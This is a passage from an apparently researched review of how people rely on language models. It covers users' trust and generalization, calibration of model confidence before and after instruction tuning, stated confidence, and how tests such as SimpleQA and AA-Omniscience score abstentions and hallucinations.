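Showing people the AI's confidence had less effect. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw predicted probabilities recovered from 35% of wrong predictions but followed fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 47%, slightly lower than with the prediction alone. Palod and colleagues cite an older study by Zhang and colleagues (2020) that suggests why. In that study, confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell which answers with the same score were right.

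Links to sources give readers another way to check a model's answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that explanations with links have reduced misplaced reliance in some studies, although few people looked closely at the evidence behind the links. Work habits matter too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 77 people did everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with a chatbot set up to give plausible misinformation. The participants who relied on it most tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start before working out what the task required. Some hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it.

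### Generalizing from one answer to another

Before delegating a question to a model, a user has to guess how well it will do, usually from its answers to other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this inference. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers did not name the model. They drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two collections, one covering 57 academic and professional subjects and the other chosen to be hard for language models.

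Most randomly chosen pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates. Seeing an answer about a television sitcom, for example, didn't change their estimates for an arithmetic question. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs likely to change someone's estimate, and they used more of those in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples of people's inferences.

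These inferences were fairly regular. On new pairs, BERT predicted whether an estimate would change with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the observed answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour was more likely to change people's confidence about a hard chemistry question than a right answer, which had little effect.

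This is sensible if the model is like model A from the earlier example, which fails only the hardest questions. It can mislead when a model has one ability but lacks another that people usually have with it. Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending but failed a short sum with negative numbers. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording.

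Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two hypothetical models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a gap few people would expect. Suppose a user has 60 arithmetic questions, 10 on single-variable calculus and 30 on multivariable calculus. The user sees that the weaker model can do only arithmetic and gives it just those 60 questions, and it gets them all right. The user then sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all the mathematics, and gives it all 100 questions. It gets 90 right but gets the 10 single-variable questions wrong.

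If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k*, the weaker model scores 60 and the stronger one scores 90 − 10*k*. The stronger model scores higher only when *k* is below 3. It scores 0 when *k* is 9, and −900 when *k* is 99, as it might be for a dangerous medical error. Yet it correctly answers every question the weaker model can, plus 30 more. If the user knew which 10 questions it would get wrong and withheld them, it would score 90 at any *k*.

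Vafa and colleagues then looked for this reversal in eight real models. They scored each model by how well people's beliefs matched its results:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b).$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the believed chance of a correct answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers divided the total by its highest possible value, so a perfect match scores 1. Each α corresponds to a level of caution. If an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good, delegating a question is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 90%. Four of the models show the pattern.

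| Chance of success required | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, had the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences.

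The evidence for that reversal is thin. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. On this reading, people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering correctly on the questions it missed, and Alpaca about 61%. Each score comes from 500 sampled pairs, the published table has no margins of error, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. GPT-4's main advantage is that it makes fewer errors, and dividing by the highest possible score removes that effect. A user who sent the same questions to both models would still get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. The hypothetical example shows that a better model can serve a cautious user worse, but the scores do not establish that GPT-4 did.

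### Teaching people where a model is weak

If users generalize badly from a few answers, someone could tell them what the model is bad at. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5-turbo, and people who had learned its weak areas answered no more questions correctly with its help than before. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suspected that counting correct answers was the wrong measure, since a person may know that the model will probably fail and still have no better answer. They gave 20 people the same lesson and asked them, before and after, whether they would use the model for each question in a set.

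After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating the model's failures. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that did not clearly match them. Everyone answered the same questions twice, and no untaught group did so for comparison, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

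Simple warnings may cover fewer of a better model's errors. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each requires and looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Fewer skills will reach that failure rate as a model improves, so the drop doesn't mean that GPT-4o's errors follow no pattern. But most of its errors occurred on skills it usually handled well, and a warning not to use the model for those skills would prevent more right answers than wrong ones.

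Experts may know roughly where a model will do worse without such lessons. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test in which models predict the results of scientific experiments, accuracy followed experts' ratings of how difficult and feasible each prediction was. The models' own confidence did not separate right from wrong predictions.

### Failure rates that depend on the user

As the example of model A showed, a model's failure rate depends on the user's mix of questions. Zhao therefore distinguishes between tests for finding faults and tests for estimating how often a system will fail in use. He illustrates the difference with a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2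 a year.

Difficult benchmarks are closer to fault-finding, since their designers choose questions that expose weaknesses. Suppose a model fails 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. Its failure rate will be 21% on a benchmark split evenly between the two, but 3.9% for a user whose questions are 95% easy.

According to the findings of Vafa and colleagues, this mix can change. If a run of good answers impresses the user, who then raises the share of hard questions from 5% to 30%, the failure rate rises from 3.9% to 13.4%, although the model hasn't changed. A reliability figure measured on last month's questions can therefore be wrong this month because the user has come to trust the model more. Users also differ in which failures they notice. If a physicist and a historian ask the same physics questions and get the same wrong answers, the historian is likely to act on more of them.

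Zhao's article sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how much failure rates vary between real users. Measuring that would require records of what individual users ask and a reliable way to grade the answers.

### Errors that look human

People have long experience of other people's mistakes, so a model that made the same mistakes might be easier to anticipate. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared human and model errors on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd one out red and the other shapes blue. The most common wrong answer colours the rightmost shape red, a rule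 that fits the first two examples but not the third.

To reconstruct such mistaken rules automatically, the researchers started with a short program that solves the puzzle and had a language model propose small edits. They kept only the edited programs that produced exactly the wrong grid a person or model had given. This worked for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the model errors, depending on the model. For both people and models, the mistaken rules were usually simpler than the correct one, and the most common fault was relying on the wrong feature, as in the example.

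LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell from these programs whether a person or a model had made an error. The classifiers did worse with stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solves 25% or 51% of the puzzles at its two lower reasoning settings, and the classifiers separated its errors from human ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at its highest setting solve 81% and 72%, compared with 60% for people. For these, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.63 and not reliably better than chance. The comparison covers only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model made errors. The classifiers also used only counts of the operations that each program added or removed, so a closer look at the errors might still reveal differences.

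The models often failed on different puzzles than people did. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Someone who gave a model all but the puzzles that people find hardest would therefore hold back many that it could solve and include some that it could not. Zhou and colleagues found much higher correlations between how hard people find items and how often models succeed on them, but they averaged over groups of items, which smooths out differences between individual items.

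Whether human-like errors are easier to foresee remains untested. The participants in this dataset solved puzzles but did not predict a model's answers. A direct test would show people a puzzle and ask whether the model will fail and, if so, what grid it will produce. The weak correlations suggest that even if people could guess the form of a mistake, they would often expect it on the wrong puzzle. Human-like errors could also be harder to catch afterwards, because a person who had made the same mistake, such as choosing the rightmost shape, would approve the model's wrong grid.

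## Confidence before and after instruction tuning

People often miss a model's errors, but the model's output may help show which answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers can look at token probability, stated confidence, and agreement, which they measure by sampling many answers and counting how many match. For the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a token probability of 0.7, state that it is 95% sure, and answer "Canberra" in 36 of 50 samples. Token probability and agreement nearly match here because the answer is short. They differ more when the model can phrase an answer in several ways or works through a problem first. Instruction tuning changes all three measures, though not always in the same direction.

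### Two early measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They listed the possible answers to each question as lettered options and read the model's probability for each letter. On several large collections of multiple-choice questions, the biggest models' probabilities closely matched how often those answers were correct. This match, called calibration, improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples.

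The result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the largest model became less accurate and less well calibrated, apparently because it chose that option too rarely. They also tested a version that Anthropic had tuned with human feedback, and its calibration looked very poor.

OpenAI published the best-known comparison in 2023, for GPT-4. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it grouped answer options A to D by the probability the model gave them and plotted each group's probability against the share of its options that were correct. The expected calibration error was 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) for the base model and 0.074 after tuning. The comparison covers only one model and one test, and the plots don't show which part of the tuning increased the error.

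### Why reward training makes a model overconfident

Base models learn by minimizing log loss. If the model gave probability *q* to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −ln *q*. Suppose the model meets many questions that it cannot tell apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. If it gives A a probability of *q*, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

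The slope, −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*), is zero at *q* = 0.6, so the model does best when the probability it gives A equals the probability that A is right.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a different optimum. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that always answers A earns 0.6. Reward training therefore pushes the model towards always giving the likelier answer. (If the reward gives nothing for abstaining, it favours guessing too.)

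Developers usually limit this push with a penalty on how far the tuned model moves from the model it started as. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the objective

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Here π₀(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after tuning, *r*(*y*) is the expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

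$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term is fixed. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So π* is the optimum, and tuning multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

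In the example, A and B start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which are also their expected rewards. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 11, and A's probability rises to about 0.92, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.52 to 0.58, and the log loss from 0.67 to 1.05. A much stronger penalty, with β = 1, would raise A's probability only to 0.65. More thorough training won't remove the overconfidence, because the overconfident distribution is the optimum of the objective.

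This calculation assumes that rewards track correctness perfectly. But *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct, which adds a second source of overconfidence.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended the log-loss argument from single tokens to whole answers. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its responses agree. Lowering the probability of every wording of its most common answer would reduce its loss, and training should already have found such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict from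 the question alone which answer it is likely to give, because the adjustment has to begin with the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss, but it is still partly an assumption that training finds these adjustments.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of answer, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many tuned ones were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained only to imitate example answers (still with log loss), and one that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the imitation-only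 version was much closer to the base model. This comparison covers only one model family, but *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods it compared.

### Newer pairs of base and tuned models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on MMLU with six open models, each in a base and a tuned version. They measured confidence using token probabilities, and the tuned version was worse calibrated than the base version in every pair.

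| Model | Calibration error of base version, points | Calibration error of tuned version, points | Wrong answers by tuned version, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

The figures for tuned models include the effect of the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. Without the template, tuning raised the error by 13.1 points on average, and the template added another 2.7.

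*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with seven or eight billion parameters, on questions about school science, common sense and the MMLU subjects. Calibration, measured by token probability, worsened after tuning in all nine combinations of model and test, and the average calibration error rose from 4.9 to 13.2 points. Accuracy changed much less, and one Llama model answered 82.2% of the science questions correctly both before and after tuning.

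*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tuned Qwen3 models had a lower calibration error and a higher AUROC than the base models, at every size tested and by all three measures of confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the Qwen3 rows above, where tuning at least tripled the calibration error. The choice of questions or the way of obtaining confidence may explain the conflict, but nobody seems to have traced the cause. Most of the evidence still indicates that tuning makes token probabilities a worse measure of confidence, at least on multiple-choice tests.

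### Asking the model how sure it is

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed getting around the problem by asking the model how confident it is. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the paper found that the confidence a tuned model states in words is better calibrated than its token probabilities. This would be useful because users of commercial models often cannot see token probabilities.

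Later results are less encouraging. Proskurina and colleagues asked each model to choose an answer and then state the probability that the answer was correct. Tuning made these stated probabilities better calibrated in six of nine cases, and the average error fell from 31.2 to 24.7 points. But in the tuned models, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in eight cases and tied in the ninth. These models are all small, so larger ones may do better.

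Some of the improvement also looks like luck. The Llama model's average stated confidence barely varied across the three tests, either before tuning (47% to 49%) or after (90% to 92%), although its accuracy after tuning ranged from 68% on MMLU to 82% on school science. The higher confidence happened to be fairly close to its accuracy on school science, the easy test, where the calibration error fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points. On MMLU, the error rose from 16.6 to 23.7 points.

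Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues set a harder task, asking models about each of a question's four options in turn, so a calibrated model should average 25% confidence. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the average calibration error was 39 points for base models and 61 for instruction-tuned models with the chat template. A model could get an error of 61 points by stating 86% for every option.

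They then moved the proposed answer from the model's side of the conversation to the user's and asked again. Confidence stated as a percentage fell by 18 points on average, and confidence stated in words, from "very low" to "very high", fell by the equivalent of 27. Kadavath and colleagues had pointed out that a base model cannot distinguish its own text from text that someone else supplied. The chat template provides that information, and tuned models give higher confidence to text marked as their own. Developers can easily make use of this by presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. Doing so also lowered the calibration error for percentages by about 18 points. However, any general drop in confidence would reduce the calibration error of a model this overconfident, even if the model separated right options from wrong ones no better than before.

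Some of a model's other self-ratings may predict its errors better than its confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks, from coding to moral judgement. After each response, the model rated its effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10, then three emotional qualities such as pleasantness, and finally its confidence. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure best, and higher effort suggested that failure was more likely. On average, each model's most predictive rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks.

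This probably overstates what a user would gain, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. They also pooled several tasks in each test, so a rating could score well by separating hard tasks from easy ones, which would be of little use for 100 questions of the same kind. Still, effort added more information to confidence than any other single rating. Effort worked best on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on recall tasks.

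### Models that reason before they answer

An answer's token probability is a much weaker measure of a model's confidence when the model writes out its reasoning first. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the next token will almost certainly be B, however doubtful the earlier steps were. Measuring confidence by how often separate attempts agree avoids this problem, because each attempt may reason differently.

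Agreement among a model's answers can also be miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues expected reasoning to make models miscalibrated, since a model that needs to work through a problem cannot predict its final answer from the question alone. Base models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right even when it was only slightly more common than the others. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder, competition-style problems. Raising or lowering a tuned model's confidence on all problems would therefore improve its calibration on one of these tests and worsen it on the other.

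Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but did not affect the correct answer. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as those with no reasoning mode.

On average, the models also rated the problems with the extra passage as easier than the clean versions. A difficulty rating is not a stated probability of being right, so the title's "more confident" goes slightly beyond what was measured. But a user who took a low difficulty rating as a sign that an answer was reliable would have trusted the models more on the versions they failed more often.

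### Larger models may only be more accurate

Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in larger base models, and a comparison of two OpenAI models on medical exam questions seems consistent with this. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of answers with a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but these two models differ in more than size.

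Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend. They measured calibration by agreement between samples and used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, and some models with under a billion parameters were very well calibrated. The 2022 study may have found a different result because it used multiple-choice questions.

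Calibration results for tuned models need more careful interpretation, because a model's accuracy limits how overconfident it can be. A model that gives every chosen answer a probability of 1 has a calibration error equal to its error rate. If its error rate falls from 40% to 20%, its calibration error also halves, even though its confidence is unchanged.

The six pairs on MMLU look much like this. The tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma has a far lower calibration error than the 4-billion one, but in both models it is about the same as the share of wrong answers. For Llama, the calibration error is 54% of the error rate in the smaller model and 53% in the larger, and for Qwen3 it is 89% and 82%. The larger tuned models are therefore better calibrated almost entirely because they are wrong less often. Among the base versions, size made no consistent difference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly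 report that stated confidence remained too high across model sizes.

### Repairing confidence without changing its order

Like the earlier model, whose confidence was 99% on right answers and 95% on wrong ones, a tuned model may be overconfident and still rank its answers correctly. Suppose a base model's top answer is right 60%, 80% and 90% of the time in three groups of two-option questions. The base model is perfectly calibrated, each answer's reward equals its chance of being right, and β is again 0.1. Under the formula for the tuned distribution, the tuned model is overconfident in all three groups but still ranks them in the right order. Dividing the logarithm of its odds by a constant, which researchers call raising the temperature, can correct the overconfidence.

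| Favourite answer is right | Probability after tuning | Probability after correction, temperature 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.917 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.9994 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99996 | 0.86 |

The tuned probabilities are in the right order, and correcting them with a single constant nearly restores the original values. The correction doesn't change AUROC, but it helps a user who needs to know whether an answer is at least 90% likely to be right.

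Adjusting the temperature sometimes works this well on real tuned models. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of their model tuned with human feedback by setting the temperature to 2.5, and the same value worked on three tests. They warned that more intensive reward training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could fix.

Choosing the constant normally requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead uses a base model's confidence as the guide. With a small Gemma model as the guide, the method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 points. On medical questions, it reduced the calibration error of a Llama model tuned by imitation and DPO from 25.2 to 5.4 points.

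Developers can also change the training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* adds a further round of tuning aimed at calibration, and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* corrects the rewards themselves. A simple reward of this kind would have the model state a confidence *c* with each answer, and pay it

$$y - (c - y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected payment is highest at *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². In the earlier example, answering A with 60% confidence earns 0.36, answering A with 92% confidence earns about 0.26, and answering B with 40% confidence earns 0.16. The model does best by choosing the likelier answer and stating its true chance of being right. This reward calibrates only the stated figure. The probability of answer A itself would still rise towards 1.

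### When the task changes

A correction for overconfidence that works on one task can fail on another. In the experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, the tuned Llama model was overconfident by about 8 points on school science and 23 on MMLU. If a developer measured the first gap and subtracted 8 points everywhere, the model would still be about 15 points overconfident on MMLU. The developer could not detect this from the model's average stated confidence, which is almost the same on both tests.

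Kadavath and colleagues directly measured the effect of changing the task. They added an output to their 52-billion-parameter base model and trained it to predict, before the model answered, whether the model would get a question right. The training labels came from 30 sampled answers to each question. They trained one version only on trivia questions and another on trivia, arithmetic, short programming tasks and LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

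| Test | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions very well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, so rescaling them using a few graded examples could have fixed most of the problem. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score there was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Its AUROC was only 0.606, so even perfectly rescaled probabilities would have done little to separate wrong answers from right ones.

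Broader training helped on every test, including GSM8K, which was still new to the model. But the model was mostly underconfident on GSM8K when trained only on trivia, and overconfident after the broader training, so a user could not have assumed even that it would be underconfident on a new kind of question.

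## Answering or abstaining when the model does not know

A confidence score helps only users who can see it and know how to read it. An abstention is simpler, because a user who gets "I don't know" will look elsewhere. Abstention especially suits factual questions, since a model that lacks a fact can rarely work it out. Zhou and colleagues found that abstention became rarer among models from 2020 to 2023. When newer models don't get a question right on one test of factual knowledge, some give a wrong answer rather than abstaining about a tenth of the time, and others do so nine tenths of the time.

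### How two tests score an abstention

In 2024, Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. A grader marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The summary score, called an F-score, is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of all questions the model gets right, and the share of its attempts that are right. For a model that attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *c* right, this comes to

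$$F = \frac{2c}{N + A}.$$

Suppose the model attempts one more question, with probability *q* of being right. On average, the attempt adds 2*q* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score *F* whenever *q* is greater than *F*/2. A model that scores 40% therefore gains on average by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 20%.

The same paper suggested a stricter scheme, which gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adopted it in *AA-Omniscience* with a penalty of one point. Their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, and the team used trial runs on leading models to keep the questions difficult. Models answer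 without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to be clear when they do not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A second model grades the responses. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking counts as not attempted. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, the three main measures are

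$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

### Hallucination rate and wrong-answer share

The hallucination rate is almost the same ratio as the wrong-answer share in the *Nature* study, *i*/(*i* + *a*). Jackson and colleagues also count partially correct answers in the denominator, so their rate is never the higher of the two.

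The gap between the hallucination rate and the wrong-answer share is small for models that abstain often and larger for models that rarely do. A model with 50 right answers, 4 partial ones, 5 wrong ones and 41 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 10% and a wrong-answer share of 11%. A model with 50 right answers, 4 partial ones, 46 wrong ones and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 92% and a wrong-answer share of 100%. A model that never abstains can therefore have a published hallucination rate of 92%.

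A model's hallucination rate is its number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, so it differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which it calls shockingly high. Out of 100 questions, the model missed 43 and answered 37 of those wrongly. Leaving partial answers aside, it gave about 94 answers, of which 39% were wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* confuses the two measures by defining the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would be impossible under that definition.

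### Accuracy and abstention in current models

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. In the table, ≈ marks a value calculated from the other published figures (the net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers).

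| Model and reasoning setting | Version | Accuracy, % | Hallucination rate, % | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68 | ≈69 | 46 | ≈22 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | ≈59 | 11 | 54 | ≈5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 1 | 65 | ≈63 | 43 | ≈22 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 1 | 61 | ≈62 | 37 | ≈24 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57 | 86 | ≈20 | ≈37 |
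| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54 | 88 | 13 | ≈41 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 81 | ≈−10 | ≈49 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | 64 | ≈0 | ≈39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | ≈49 | 5 | ≈31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 26 | ≈−6 | ≈22 |

Neither accuracy nor model size predicts the hallucination rate well. The six models that got more than half the questions right have rates from 11% to 88%. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard of August 2026, at 1%. Grok 4, which has three trillion parameters according to a statement by Elon Musk that Artificial Analysis (2025) cites, had a rate of 64%.

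A model with a low hallucination rate can still get most of its answers wrong. The rate is the share of missed questions, including abstentions, that the model answered incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 each gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, but Haiku's rate is much lower because it missed 84 questions and Fable 5 missed only 35. Haiku got only 16 questions right, so about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 25% for Fable 5. Haiku abstained on most of the questions it could not answer, but its remaining answers still needed checking.

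These questions are much harder than most questions people ask a chatbot, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday error rates. A few of the counted errors are also just differences in format. For example, the grader is instructed to mark "1.5" as incorrect when the correct software version is 1.5.0.

### Why a base model makes factual errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that factual errors begin during base model training and persist because most tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

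Their argument about base models relates producing true statements to recognizing them. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from *E*. Any language model can take this quiz if someone adds a rule: accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and reject it otherwise. Write err_quiz for the share of quiz items that the rule gets wrong, and err for the probability that the model itself generates an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

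$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own output passes the threshold and how often training text does.

The two kinds of quiz mistake are separate cases in the proof. Every error that the rule accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the fraction of errors accepted is smaller than the model's chance of generating one of the accepted errors.

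The other mistake is rejecting a valid statement. If δ is small, the model generates below-threshold statements about as often as they occur in the training text. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest are errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound, and the factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half of the quiz.

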